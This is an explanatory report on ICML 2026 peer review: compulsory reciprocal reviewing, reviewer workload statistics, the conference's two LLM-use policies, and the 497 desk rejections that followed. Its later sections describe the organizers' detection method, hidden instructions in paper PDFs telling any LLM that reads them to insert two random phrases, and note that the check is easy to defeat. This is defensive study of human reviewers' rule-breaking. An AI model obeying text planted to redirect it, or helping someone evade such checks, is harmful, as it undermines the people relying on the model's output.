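# Required reviewing, reviewer workload and AI use in ICML 2026 peer review

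## ICML's reviewing duty and its two AI policies

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the largest yearly machine learning conferences. Researchers submit papers, other researchers review them, and ICML accepts about a quarter. Since 2025, ICML has required most submissions to name one author who will review other people's papers for the same conference, which supplies many of its reviewers. Organizers call this reciprocal reviewing, and the named author is the submission's reciprocal reviewer.

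On 18 March 2026 ICML's organizers announced that they had rejected 497 papers because the reciprocal reviewers named on them had used a large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Those reviewers had agreed to review without one (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026).

ICML had required these people to review, so it is natural to suspect that they gave the work to AI because they never wanted to do it and had too many papers to read. Whether that is right depends partly on whom the rule covered, what it let them refuse, and what they had promised.

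### How ICML reviews a paper

Authors upload an anonymous paper of up to eight pages, plus appendices, and the reviewers are anonymous too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study that the 2026 organizers helped to run on their own conference, describes who then handles the paper. Reviewers read it and recommend a decision. An area chair, a more senior researcher, manages the reviewers of a group of papers, checks the quality of their reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs and discuss borderline papers with them. The program chairs, four in 2026, run the whole process and set its rules.

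A reviewer's work lasts more than two months. In late January 2026, reviewers marked the submissions they would like to read. They had from 12 February to 12 March to write their reviews, and until mid-April they were expected to read the authors' replies and discuss the papers. For each paper, ICML asked for a summary in the reviewer's own words, an assessment of strengths and weaknesses, separate scores for soundness, presentation, significance and originality, questions for the authors, and an overall recommendation on a scale from 1 to 6. According to ICML's guidance, checking whether the proofs and experiments support a paper's claims is often the slowest part. The rejections of 18 March came six days after the review deadline, before the discussion with authors began.

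In computer science the conference paper is usually the main publication, whereas in many other sciences a conference talk precedes the journal article that counts. ICML reviews full papers and publishes the accepted ones in its proceedings, and Kim and colleagues note that researchers often rate such papers as highly as journal articles or higher. Peer review also informs decisions about jobs, tenure and grants, according to the 2027 program chairs of ICLR, another large machine learning conference. ICML forbids authors to have the same paper under review elsewhere, so an author whose paper is rejected has to start again at another venue. This is why the threat of rejection gives organizers so much power over reviewers. A desk rejection is a decision by organizers to turn a paper away for breaking a rule or failing a basic check, whatever the reviewers thought of it.

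### What the duty required in 2026

ICML's program chairs recruited some of the 2026 reviewers ahead of the conference, area chairs called in others at short notice for particular papers, and the rest were reciprocal reviewers.

ICML's call for papers set out two requirements for authors. Under the per-submission requirement, every paper had to name at least one qualified author who agreed to review. One person could be the named reviewer on at most two papers, a new limit that year. A paper was exempt if none of its authors qualified, or if every qualified author was already the named reviewer on two papers or was serving as an area chair, senior area chair or organizer.

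Under the per-author requirement, anyone with four or more submissions had to review, even if no paper had named them as a reviewer. People who held one of the same senior roles were exempt. The program chairs could lower the threshold to three papers if qualified reviewers ran short.

A professor who is the only qualified author on five submissions must review, because she has more than three. She can be the named reviewer on two of them, and the other three are exempt. A colleague with three submissions, each with a qualified student among its authors, can name the students and review nothing, provided the chairs leave the threshold at four submissions. The duty therefore falls first on the team of authors, who decide which of them will review. A particular author has to review only if they have more than three submissions, or if their co-authors are all unqualified or already committed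 to reviewing for other submissions.

To qualify, a reviewer needed research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student and at least two peer-reviewed papers in a related venue as a primary author. ICML left the meaning of "primary author" to each person's judgment and encouraged first-time reviewers to find a mentor. It did not punish teams that named an unqualified person in good faith, and it warned that the program chairs might loosen the criteria. The target reviewing load was five to six papers per reviewer per cycle, and ICML let nobody ask for fewer. Its listed exemptions all concerned qualifications, the limit of two papers, or other service to the conference, and did not include illness, parental leave or lack of time.

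ICML could desk-reject a paper that named no reviewer and had no exemption. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer who neglected the job could lose every submission on which they were an author, regardless of merit, and so could their co-authors. Late reviews, poor reviews and breaches of the LLM policy all counted as neglect. This applied to any reviewer with a paper at the conference, including invited reviewers. The program chairs did not go that far in March. By their description, they rejected a paper when the reviewer named on it had broken the ban, which would have spared other papers by the same person.

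### From volunteers to a duty

Conferences asked authors to volunteer as reviewers well before requiring them to review. Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) report in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* that NeurIPS, another large general machine learning conference, found 36% of its 2016 reviewers by asking for a willing author from each submission. 70% of these recruits were PhD students. In 2020, ICML's chairs still invited about two thirds of its reviewers, and the conference also used volunteers who had already published and reviewed. ICML's 2024 call for papers still did not require authors to review.

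Within about a year, several conferences began requiring authors to review. In April 2024 ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service shared by the main language processing conferences, began requiring one author of each submission to volunteer as a reviewer. ICLR followed for its 2025 conference, whose papers were due in October 2024. Its *Call for Papers* required anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers. Every submission also needed one author registered to review at least three papers, unless no author qualified. ICML's call for its July 2025 conference introduced both requirements, with a threshold of four submissions instead of three, but did not limit how many submissions could name the same person as reviewer. In 2025 NeurIPS also required an author to be nominated as a reviewer for every submission.

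A shortage of reviewers was one reason for requiring authors to review. ICLR's 2027 chairs attribute the shortage to the field's growth, since a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough people able to judge all the work its members want to publish. Fairness was another reason. CVPR, the computer vision conference, had about 9,000 reviewers and more than 30,000 authors in 2024. Its organizers thought it unfair that so many authors received reviews without writing any, so in 2025 they required all authors to review if asked. ICML's chairs made the same appeal more mildly. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues expect authors "to give back to the community" for the reviews they receive.

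ICML gave no reason for its two-paper limit, but the experience of the language conferences suggests one. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle* (2025), some big laboratories submitted many papers with the same senior author on all of them, so they received far more reviews than they wrote. ACL Rolling Review responded by making every qualified author subject to reviewing duty. Its organizers expected the average load to fall to about four papers, based on a simulation on an earlier cycle.

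That expectation complicates the case against compulsory reviewing. A duty to review may bring in reluctant people, but it also spreads the same papers over more reviewers. If overwork drives reviewers to use LLMs, then dropping the duty without reducing submissions would leave each remaining volunteer with more work, and possibly more reason to cheat.

*Position* (2025), a paper that proposes a conference track for refuting earlier work, calls reviewers unpaid "volunteers or conscripts", and ICML's reviewer pool includes both.

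### One ban becomes two policies

In 2025 ICML banned all use of generative AI in reviewing. It reasoned that submissions are confidential, so reviewers may not pass them to outside services, and that automatically produced reviews would damage the conference's credibility.

The 2026 program chairs replaced the single ban with a choice between two policies. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, report that some senior researchers told them a total ban was unrealistic, while others stressed the harm of letting LLMs do the reviewing. Two small surveys of past reviewers in November 2025 also found opinion split. The chairs concluded that any uniform rule would alienate a large part of the field.

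Policy A, the conservative policy, forbids LLMs at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B, the permissive policy, allows an LLM to help the reviewer understand a paper and its background and to polish text the reviewer has written, but not to judge the paper. The reviewer may ask what a concept means or which earlier papers are related, but may not ask for a summary of the paper, its strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or an outline or draft of the review. ICML suggested that reviewers read the paper with the LLM at hand, set the LLM aside while writing the summary, criticisms and verdict, and return to it for the final polish. Policy B also requires an LLM that does not train on users' input, a condition the chairs conceded they could not realistically enforce.

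Either way, reviewers had to read the whole main text and answer for every word of the review.

Authors and reviewers made their policy choices before papers were matched with reviewers. Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper or allow either. Kim and colleagues report that 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%) required the conservative policy. Reviewers could state a preference for one policy or accept either. Of the 16,824 reviewers the chairs asked, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one, and 49.9% accepted either. Each reviewer then received a single policy for all their papers. Papers that required the conservative policy went only to reviewers working under it, while the others could go to reviewers under either policy. Within these limits, the chairs made some assignments at random so they could later compare the policies.

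The rules allowed the chairs to assign the conservative policy to reviewers who preferred the permissive one, but the chairs did not do so. In their March statement, Agarwal and colleagues say that everyone under the conservative policy had either chosen it or declared both policies acceptable, and that no one who strongly preferred the permissive policy was assigned to the conservative one. This covers the reviewers who had a choice. Another 486 reviewers, whom area chairs called in during the reviewing period, had to follow the conservative policy, as did the separate pool of reviewers for position papers, which argue a viewpoint instead of reporting new research.

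The review form also required reviewers to affirm that they had followed their assigned policy and understood that they could lose their own submissions for breaking it. A reviewer who read that statement could hardly have been unaware of the rule.

Still, only 2,726 reviewers preferred the conservative policy's ban on LLMs, rather than merely accepting it. ICML gave its area chairs a target of four reviewers per paper and aimed to assign each reviewer at most six papers. On those targets, the 7,041 papers that required the conservative policy needed about 4,700 reviewers. The rest had to come largely from people who had said they would accept either policy. Some of them presumably used LLMs in their daily work and thought they could manage a few reviews without them.

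### The clause that ties the ban to the duty

The program chairs saw that the system would fail if many authors demanded reviews without AI and few reviewers offered them. So they added a reciprocity clause to the existing reviewing duty. Any reviewer who was also an author of a paper that required the conservative policy had to be willing to review under that policy too. Past reviewers had overwhelmingly called this fair in the November survey, and the chairs hoped that people would follow a rule they thought was fair. They also expected less conflict than under the earlier bans, because reviewers would now largely be opting in.

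However, the clause qualifies the claim that everyone under the ban had agreed to it, because it bound every reviewer on the author list, including those who had not wanted the demand. Suppose a doctoral student uses an LLM for most of her writing, and her supervisor requires the conservative policy for their joint paper. If she is the paper's reciprocal reviewer, she must declare herself willing to review without AI, whatever she would have chosen alone. She counts in the chairs' records as having accepted the ban, and she did, but her co-author's decision and her need to publish had left her little choice.

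A team that wanted to be able to use LLMs for reviewing could allow the permissive policy for its paper, and teams did so for about 70% of main-track papers. Their duty to review did not require them to work without AI, although those who accepted either policy could still end up under the ban.

### Three ways the duty could lead to AI use

Complaints about compulsory reviewing tend to run together three different mechanisms, which predict different things.

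One reason reciprocal reviewers might break the AI ban is reluctance. The duty enlists people who would not have volunteered, and they may do as little as they can get away with. Zhong (2026) makes this argument in *Position*, which favours rewarding reviewers with spendable credits. Zhong suspects that people forced to review mainly want to finish the task so that their own paper survives, and that they therefore write rushed or templated reviews. Zhong gives no data for this, and the criticism is aimed at conferences that call on every eligible author. ICML's rule is milder, since co-authors can pass the job to whoever minds it least. The argument extends to AI only if an LLM is the easiest way to produce something that looks like a review. That is plausible, but reciprocal reviewers also have more reason to fear the penalty, because they always have a paper to lose and invited reviewers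 may not. If reluctance outweighs that fear, reciprocal reviewers should break the ban more often than invited ones with similar experience and a similar load.

Being unable to decline is a different problem because it can affect people who are willing to review. A volunteer who has a bad month can decline or ask for fewer papers. ICML's reciprocal reviewers could hand over to a co-author or withdraw the paper around the time of submission, but ICML listed no way out for people whose circumstances changed after reviewing started, and it offered no reduced load. By contrast, ICLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* for 2025 pointed authors to a form for requesting an exception, and ACL Rolling Review considered exemptions case by case. If being unable to decline led reviewers to use AI, they would have done so for lack of time. One would then expect those who broke the ban to blame deadlines and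 workload, and many of them to have nothing against reviewing itself.

The duty may also bring in less experienced reviewers. ICML's bar was the same for everyone, but program chairs who pick their own reviewers can choose people well above it, whereas a team of authors may well name its most junior qualified member. A novice might use an LLM to follow an unfamiliar proof, or to sound more certain than they are. There is some evidence that inexperience alone doesn't lead to bad reviews. For ICML 2020, Stelmakh and colleagues recruited 52 reviewers, nearly all of them students or recent graduates and most too inexperienced to pass ICML's usual filters. Senior committee members rated their reviews at 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 2.08 for the regular pool, and the novices wrote about two thirds more text. But these 52 had applied for the job, had written the best trial reviews among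 134 candidates, and could ask a senior researcher questions. A student nominated by a supervisor may be neither as willing nor as well supported, and reviewers in 2020 didn't have ChatGPT. If inexperience leads reviewers to break the ban, junior reviewers should break it more often than senior ones even among those who were invited.

Habit is a simpler explanation that competes with all three mechanisms. People who write everything with an LLM may write their reviews with one too, whether or not they were required to review. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 48,340 people in which roughly half of the employees, who were under no conference reviewing duty, admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organization's rules. Some noncompliance, meaning use of an LLM that the assigned policy forbids, was therefore likely at ICML even if every reviewer had volunteered, and the duty can only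 account for any noncompliance beyond that.

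## Conference records: submissions, reviewers and papers per reviewer

According to Kim and colleagues, ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, nearly four times as many. The number of reviewers also grew, so the rise in submissions alone doesn't show that each reviewer had more papers to read or that overwork led to the AI use.

### Submissions and reviewers since 2023

Rapid growth in submissions and complaints about it both predate chatbots. *Avoiding a Tragedy of the Commons in the Peer Review Process* (2019) reported that ICML's submissions had risen by 47% in a year and described reviewers as overtaxed.

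ICML's fact sheets for 2024 and 2025 give accepted papers and acceptance rates but no submission totals. ICML (2024) accepted just over 2,600 main-track papers at a rate of 27.5%, which implies about 9,500 submissions. ICML (2025) accepted 3,260 at 27%, which implies about 12,100. A forum thread, CSPaper's *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, gives consistent exact figures of 9,473 for 2024 and 12,107 for 2025, the latter from an email by the organizers. Submissions then doubled to 24,661 in 2026. ICML (2026) lists them all as main-track papers, although 743 were position papers. A small part of the doubling comes from a change in counting, because the 2026 figure includes desk rejections and the 2025 figure does not.

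| Year | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs | Submissions per reviewer | Submissions per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9,473 | 7,474 | 492 | 1.27 | 19.3 |
| 2025 | 12,107 | 10,943 | 1,161 | 1.11 | 10.4 |
| 2026 | 24,661 | 17,886 | 1,728 | 1.38 | 14.3 |

In 2025, when ICML first required authors to review, the reviewer pool grew by 46% and submissions by 28%. In 2026 the pool grew by another 63%, but submissions grew by 104%.

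The 2025 pattern also appeared at ICLR and NeurIPS, which introduced their own reviewing requirements that year. According to counts in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), submissions rose by 60% and the number of reviewers by 105% at ICLR, compared with 38% and 50% at NeurIPS. These increases are consistent with compulsory reviewing enlarging the pool. However, the organizers may also have invited more people that year, and it is hard to say how much the requirement contributed without figures from a similar conference that still relied on volunteers.

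*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a paper on redesigning peer review for very large conferences, argues that reviewing hours grow with the number of papers while the number of reviewers lags behind. At ICML, reviewers lagged behind submissions in 2026 but not in 2025. ICML's integrity chairs, Su and Su, make a narrower claim in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. This may be true even for 2025, because required reviewing brings in anyone who meets the minimum qualifications, and the number of reviewers doesn't measure how good the new ones are.

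### How many papers each reviewer had

The average reviewing load follows from three numbers:

load per reviewer = reviews per paper × papers ÷ reviewers

Kim and colleagues count 90,822 reviews of 23,918 papers by a pool of 17,310 reviewers on the 2026 main track. That is 3.8 reviews per paper and 1.38 papers per reviewer, or an average of about 5.2 reviews per reviewer.

This is within ICML's target of five to six. The year before, ICML had aimed for "around five", again not counting reduced loads. The number of reviews needed could by itself explain the higher target. ICML wanted four reviewers on every paper, which on the main track meant 95,672 reviews. The 17,310 reviewers would have produced only 86,550 at five reviews each, and 103,860 at six. The plan therefore needed about 92% of the pool's capacity even at six each, which left little room for people who fell ill, dropped out or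 had no suitable papers left to review. The main track got about 5% fewer reviews than four per paper. Some reviewers presumably never delivered, and some papers may have left the process before their reviews were due.

The average of 5.2 is probably a little low for a typical reviewer. It includes the 486 people whom area chairs called in during the reviewing period, often perhaps for a single paper. If each of them wrote one review, everyone else averaged 5.4. Lists of reviewers can also include people who never write a review. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) notes that ICLR's 2026 fact sheet lists 21,674 reviewers, but its organizers' retrospective counts 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers. That is an average of 3.5 reviews per listed reviewer, or 4.2 per reviewer who wrote any. If the same proportion of ICML's reviewers were inactive, the rest would have averaged 6.3, which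 is more than ICML meant to assign to anyone, so its proportion was probably smaller.

ICML's fact sheets don't include the number of reviews, so comparing 2026 with earlier years requires assuming one. If papers had also received 3.8 reviews each in 2024 and 2025, the average load would have been 4.8 papers per reviewer in 2024 and 4.2 in 2025, compared with 5.2 in 2026. On that assumption, the load rose by about a quarter from 2025 to 2026, while submissions doubled, and by less than a tenth from 2024 to 2026, while submissions grew by 160%.

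The load per reviewer probably rose from 2025 to 2026. For the two loads to be equal, papers in 2025 would have had to receive an average of 4.7 reviews. That is unlikely, because ICML was then seeking emergency reviews only for papers with fewer than three. The 2024 load would equal that of 2026 if papers in 2024 received an average of 4.1 reviews, which is quite possible, so the load may not have risen since 2024. Either way, the load per reviewer rose far more slowly than submissions did.

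This weakens the simplest overwork explanation, that reviewers turned to AI because the growth in submissions gave each of them more papers to review. It doesn't rule out overwork, because five papers may also have been too many in 2024, when LLMs were less useful for reviewing and fewer people used them regularly.

ICML's figures also exclude the reviewing that the same people do for other conferences. ICML set its 2026 deadline after ICLR had announced its decisions, so authors could resubmit a paper that ICLR had just rejected. An author who did this and reviewed an average load for both conferences wrote nine or ten reviews in total. A researcher's total for the year could therefore have risen a good deal even if no single conference asked for more reviews.

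### What the reviewing duty does to the load

At the 2026 averages, a reciprocal reviewer named on one paper writes 5.2 reviews and that paper needs 3.8, leaving 1.4 for other people's papers. If the same person is the named reviewer on two papers, those papers need 7.6 reviews, 2.4 more than that person writes. A paper with no qualified author needs 3.8 reviews and contributes none. The shortfall is largest for the professor who is the only qualified author on five submissions, because her papers need 19 reviews and she writes about five.

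If ICML had no invited reviewers and no exemptions, and every paper named a different person, each reviewer would have to write 3.8 reviews on average. If everyone were named on two papers, each would have to write 7.6. Neither figure depends on the number of submissions, so growth alone would not add to anyone's load. The load rises when each reviewer is named on more papers or when more papers are exempt, and it falls when the chairs recruit outside reviewers.

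Even if all 17,886 reviewers had been reciprocal reviewers, at least 6,775 of the 24,661 submissions to ICML 2026 (27%) would have added nobody to the pool. The true number was higher because the chairs invited some of those reviewers. Some of these papers shared a reviewer with another paper, some were exempt, and some named an unqualified reviewer, whom ICML removed from the pool after checking the registration forms.

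Reviewer load depends on whether submissions grow because more people submit or because the same people submit more. *Science Utopia?* (2026) simulates both cases with LLMs acting as researchers. In the baseline, the community submitted 193 papers in the tenth year and each active reviewer wrote 2.25 reviews. When institutions also hired new researchers every year, submissions rose to 364, but the load fell slightly, to 2.07, because the newcomers reviewed too. When the population stayed fixed and authors could resubmit rejected papers, submissions rose to 489 and the load nearly tripled, to 6.64. With both changes, submissions reached 867, but the load was 5.48, lower than with resubmission alone. The sizes of these effects depend on the simulation's setup and shouldn't be applied to ICML. The mechanism should still apply, because resubmissions add reviewing work without adding reviewers.

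In 2026, 18,109 ICML submissions were rejected or withdrawn, and many will presumably be resubmitted to other conferences. If those conferences require authors to review, authors must name a reviewer again for each resubmission, so the conferences may get the reviews they need without raising the average number of papers per reviewer. The named author then has to review again because of the same paper.

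The program chairs were also worried about authors who submit many small variations on one theme, a habit Agarwal and colleagues think generative AI has made worse. Such authors strain the system more than newcomers with one paper each, since many of their papers may bring no additional reviewer. The rise from 1.11 to 1.38 submissions per reviewer is equally consistent with this habit and with an influx of beginners who don't yet qualify to review. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cautions that conference counts don't establish that automation caused the growth in submissions.

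Despite its gaps, the reviewing duty probably kept the load much lower. With only the 7,474 reviewers of 2024, the last year without the duty, each reviewer would have had to write about 12 reviews for the 2026 main track. The chairs would surely have recruited more volunteers, but they would have needed nearly 10,000 more to bring the load down to 5.2 reviews each.

### Weeks and hours

Reviewers had four weeks to write their reviews, so the average reviewer had to finish one about every five days alongside their own research or job.

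ICML counts reviews but not the hours spent on them, so how long reviewers spent is unknown. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* argues that a proper estimate of workload would need data on assignments, reviewers' time, the checking each paper required and the papers themselves. As an illustration, if a review takes four hours, the average load is 21 hours, or about five hours a week for four weeks. If it takes ten, the load is 52 hours, or 13 a week. Most researchers could probably find five hours a week by giving up an evening or two, but 13 hours a week amounts to a part-time job, and a reviewer who started in the last week would have had to do little else. This range is realistic enough to explain why some reviewers might find five papers manageable and others might not.

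Reviewing time also depends on how well the papers match the reviewer's expertise. Replacement reviewers whom authors nominated late at first saw lists of papers far from their field, because the system had calculated its matching scores before they joined. ICML told them it would recalculate the scores. Reviewers who were still assigned unfamiliar papers needed more time for each and had more use for an LLM that could explain the background.

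The discussion with authors took more time, with messages of up to 5,000 characters. In 2026, ICML also began requiring reviewers to write a final justification for each paper, taking account of both the paper and the authors' reply. A reviewer with five papers in both 2025 and 2026 therefore had somewhat more to do in 2026.

ICML protected reviewers from being overloaded with emergency reviews. When reviews were missing, area chairs looked for emergency reviewers, but ICML told them not to approach anyone whose quota was full. Reviewers could also refuse extra papers, because they had to accept an invitation before being assigned one.

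ICML announced the same target number of papers for all reviewers, whether it had invited them or their co-authors had named them as reciprocal reviewers. So if reciprocal reviewers broke the AI ban more often than invited ones, a heavier load at ICML is unlikely to be the reason, unless the actual assignments differed considerably from the target. Reciprocal reviewers could still have had less time for the same number of papers, or more reviewing for other conferences.

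### Area chairs

The 1,728 area chairs had an average of about 14 submissions and 54 reviews each. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, area chair Mao (2026) reports having 16 papers, substantially more than at any conference in previous years. Mao had to take the time from work and weekends, and "found it hard".

The average number of submissions per area chair has changed less steadily than Mao's experience suggests. ICML more than doubled its area chairs in 2025, which cut the average from 19 in 2024 to 10, before it rose to 14 in 2026. In 2025, ICLR had 14.1 submissions per listed area chair and NeurIPS had 13.0, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, which warns that such ratios are not the same as the number of papers people were assigned.

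ICML expected area chairs to chase late reviews and make sure each paper received at least three good ones. Area chairs had from 13 to 23 March to fill the gaps with emergency reviewers, and could review a paper themselves as a last resort. They then ran the discussion, rated each reviewer and wrote a reasoned recommendation for every paper by 13 April, one day after the discussion closed. ICML also began flagging papers whose scores conflicted with the authors' own ranking of their submissions, so that area chairs could recheck the reviews or find an extra reviewer. ICML's instructions forbade area chairs from using generative AI for any of this work.

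Area chairs were best placed to notice a careless or machine-written review, but each had more than 50 reviews and limited time to check them. They also didn't know which AI policy each reviewer was under, an arrangement Mao found confusing. If they suspected that an LLM had helped with a review, they couldn't tell whether the reviewer had broken a rule. ICML told them to judge reviews at face value and to report only strong evidence of AI writing, such as invented citations.

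## Measured AI use: hidden phrases, a text classifier and a randomized experiment

ICML's 2026 program chairs checked for violations of the AI ban themselves instead of leaving this to area chairs. They hid instructions to LLMs in the papers and searched the reviews for signs that an LLM had followed them. The conference also ran a randomized experiment on the two policies, and its researchers ran a sample of the reviews through a classifier that detects AI-written text. These methods give very different estimates of how much reviewers used AI, and only the hidden instructions produced figures about reciprocal reviewers.

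### The hidden-phrase check

The chairs added hidden text to each paper's PDF that instructed any LLM reading it to include two particular phrases in any review it wrote. For each paper, Agarwal and colleagues drew the two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000. If both appeared in a review of that paper, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to an LLM and used some of its output. A person then read every match to rule out reviewers who had spotted the instruction and were only mentioning it.

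Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* and explained why the phrases should be random. A detector that looks for typical features of LLM prose will repeatedly and wrongly flag the same people if they happen to write that way. Writing habits also change, partly because people now read so much LLM text, so old reviews are a poor guide to how humans write today. Random phrases avoid both problems because they are drawn without regard to the reviewer and each paper gets a new pair, so no personal style makes a false match likely.

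The chance of a false match is easy to work out. Suppose a review written without AI happens to contain k of the N phrases in the dictionary. The chance that both phrases drawn for that paper are among them is

k(k − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

With N = 170,000 and k = 8, this is about 1 in 500 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy contained eight such phrases, the chance of even one false match among them would be about 1 in 10,000. The chairs gave the same figure for their check, so it is very unlikely that they accused anyone because of a coincidence.

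The check was much less good at finding violations. Agarwal and colleagues called it easy to defeat, and it was publicly known for almost the whole reviewing period. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Even so, the chairs thought they might catch only the most careless reviewers, those who give the paper to an LLM and copy its answer into the review. There were therefore at least as many violations as flagged reviews, and probably many more.

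### The March 2026 rejections

The chairs flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all working under the conservative policy. According to Kim and colleagues, these reviewers could see their policy on their main page of the reviewing website and again on every paper they had to review.

The chairs removed all 795 reviews. For 51 reviewers, about a tenth of those flagged, the check had matched more than half of their reviews, and the chairs deleted all of their reviews and dropped them from the reviewer pool. The chairs also desk-rejected every paper whose reciprocal reviewer was among the 506 flagged, which affected 398 reviewers and 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. ICML let nobody be the named reviewer on more than two papers, so if each paper had a single named reviewer, 299 of these reviewers must have lost one paper and 99 must have lost two.

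The penalty also created work for people who had followed the rules. Area chairs had to replace the deleted reviews, and the chairs warned them that reviewers whose paper had just been rejected might stop responding. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. At the conference's average of 3.8 reviews per paper, reviewers may have written up to 1,900 reviews of the rejected papers.

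In the original version of their statement, the chairs (Agarwal and colleagues) attributed the 497 papers to 506 reciprocal reviewers, but 506 was the number of all the reviewers they had flagged. On 26 March they corrected the figure to 398 and explained that the other 108 "were not reciprocal reviewers of active submissions". In the same update, they added the 1 in 10,000 error figure and thanked the reviewers who had written to accept responsibility.

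Semafor, a news site, wrongly reported that ICML bans AI in reviewing and had caught about 2% of authors. The ban covered only reviewers under the conservative policy, and the 2% was a share of papers. ICML 2026 had 76,159 authors, so even if all 506 flagged reviewers were authors, they would be 0.7% of the total. Kim and colleagues report that 63% of reviewers worked under the conservative policy, which is about 11,000 people, so the chairs flagged between 4% and 5% of those who could have broken the ban.

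Nine in ten flagged reviewers had matches in half of their reviews or fewer, and the average was 1.6 matches each. If a reviewer had pasted in an LLM's answer for all five of their papers, and the hidden instruction worked 80% of the time, independently for each paper, the check would have matched at least three of the five reviews with a probability of about 94%. Most flagged reviewers therefore either pasted in LLM answers for only some of their papers or used LLMs in ways that the check often missed. If they were selective, that looks more like running out of time, or getting stuck on an unfamiliar paper, than like a general refusal to do the job. But the evidence is weak, because the 80% comes from the chairs' own trials and some models may have ignored the instruction nearly every time.

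The chairs stated only that the reviewers had used an LLM at some point in writing the flagged reviews. They wrote that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

### Did reciprocal reviewers break the ban more often?

At least 398 of the 506 flagged reviewers, or 79%, were reciprocal reviewers. ICML has not published the share of reciprocal reviewers among everyone under the ban, so we can't tell from this figure whether people who have to review are more likely to cheat. The figure would show that they are only if that share were clearly below 79%.

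The answer changes completely within a realistic range of shares of reciprocal reviewers. Based on 11,000 reviewers under the conservative policy, the table shows what percentage of each group the chairs would have flagged at several possible shares.

| Reciprocal share of reviewers under the ban | Reciprocal reviewers flagged | Other reviewers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 5.2% | 3.3% |
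| 79% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 4.0% | 9.8% |

Reciprocal reviewers broke the ban more than twice as often as the others if they made up 60% of the group, but less than half as often if they made up 90%.

Of the 1,311 ICML reviewers who answered Kim and colleagues' survey, 940 (72%) had also submitted a paper. Every reciprocal reviewer is an author, but some authors who review are not the named reviewer on a paper, so reciprocal reviewers made up at most 72% of the sample. If the same limit held for everyone under the ban, the chairs flagged reciprocal reviewers at least 1.4 times as often as others.

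That is the best available hint that required reviewing is associated with more AI use, but it is weak. The survey reached only a small part of the reviewer pool and ran in July, after ICML had rejected nearly three quarters of its submissions. People whose papers were rejected may have been less inclined to answer the survey, or to tick "author" when asked for their role. If the true share of authors was seven percentage points higher than in the sample, the difference could disappear.

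Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. The chairs invited some reviewers who had also submitted papers, and co-authors could name such a person as their reciprocal reviewer. The 398 reciprocal reviewers therefore include people who might have reviewed without any duty. The other 108 may include people who joined as reciprocal reviewers but whose papers had since left the process, because the chairs counted only active submissions. Someone who reviews five papers also has about five times as many chances of a match as someone whom an area chair recruited late to review one. If the late recruits mostly wrote a single review, non-reciprocal reviewers would look more honest than they were.

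The 497 rejections resulted from the rule that tied a paper to its named reviewer. Without that rule, the chairs could have found the same 506 reviewers and 795 reviews and rejected no papers. The 108 reviewers who were not named on an active submission lost their flagged reviews, and some were removed from the reviewer pool, but no paper was rejected because of them. The number of rejections therefore measures the reach of the penalty. It would have been the same even if reciprocal reviewers had broken the ban at a lower rate than anyone else, as long as 398 of them had still broken it.

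### Matches under the permissive policy

The chairs also searched reviews written under the permissive policy but took no action on the matches. Kim and colleagues report matches in about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 such reviews, compared with 1.5% of the 53,000 under the conservative policy.

Some of the 2.9% broke no rule. The permissive policy let reviewers give the paper to an LLM and have it polish their text, which might have put the hidden phrases in their reviews. Having an LLM write the review would also have put them there, but both policies prohibited that.

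Reviewers under both policies had the same duty to review and the same target load, so duty and load are unlikely to explain the difference between the two rates. The rate was half as high under the ban, but that difference can't be attributed entirely to the ban. Most reviewers under the permissive policy had asked for it, presumably because they already relied on LLMs, and most of those who disliked LLMs had chosen the ban. Separating a policy's effect from the habits of the people who choose it requires assigning the policy at random.

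### What happened when ICML assigned the policies at random

ICML's organizers did this twice within the same review process, once with papers and once with reviewers.

The experiment on papers started with the 16,877 main-track papers whose authors had allowed the permissive policy. A random tenth of these, 1,686 papers, were switched to the conservative policy, and the other 15,191 stayed under the permissive one. The switched papers went only to reviewers who were banned from using AI, while many of the others had a mix of reviewers from the two policies.

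| Outcome | Switched to the conservative policy | Left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected or withdrawn | 73.0% | 73.5% |
| Accepted as regular papers | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Accepted as spotlights (highlighted papers) | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
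| Average rated quality (standardized) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

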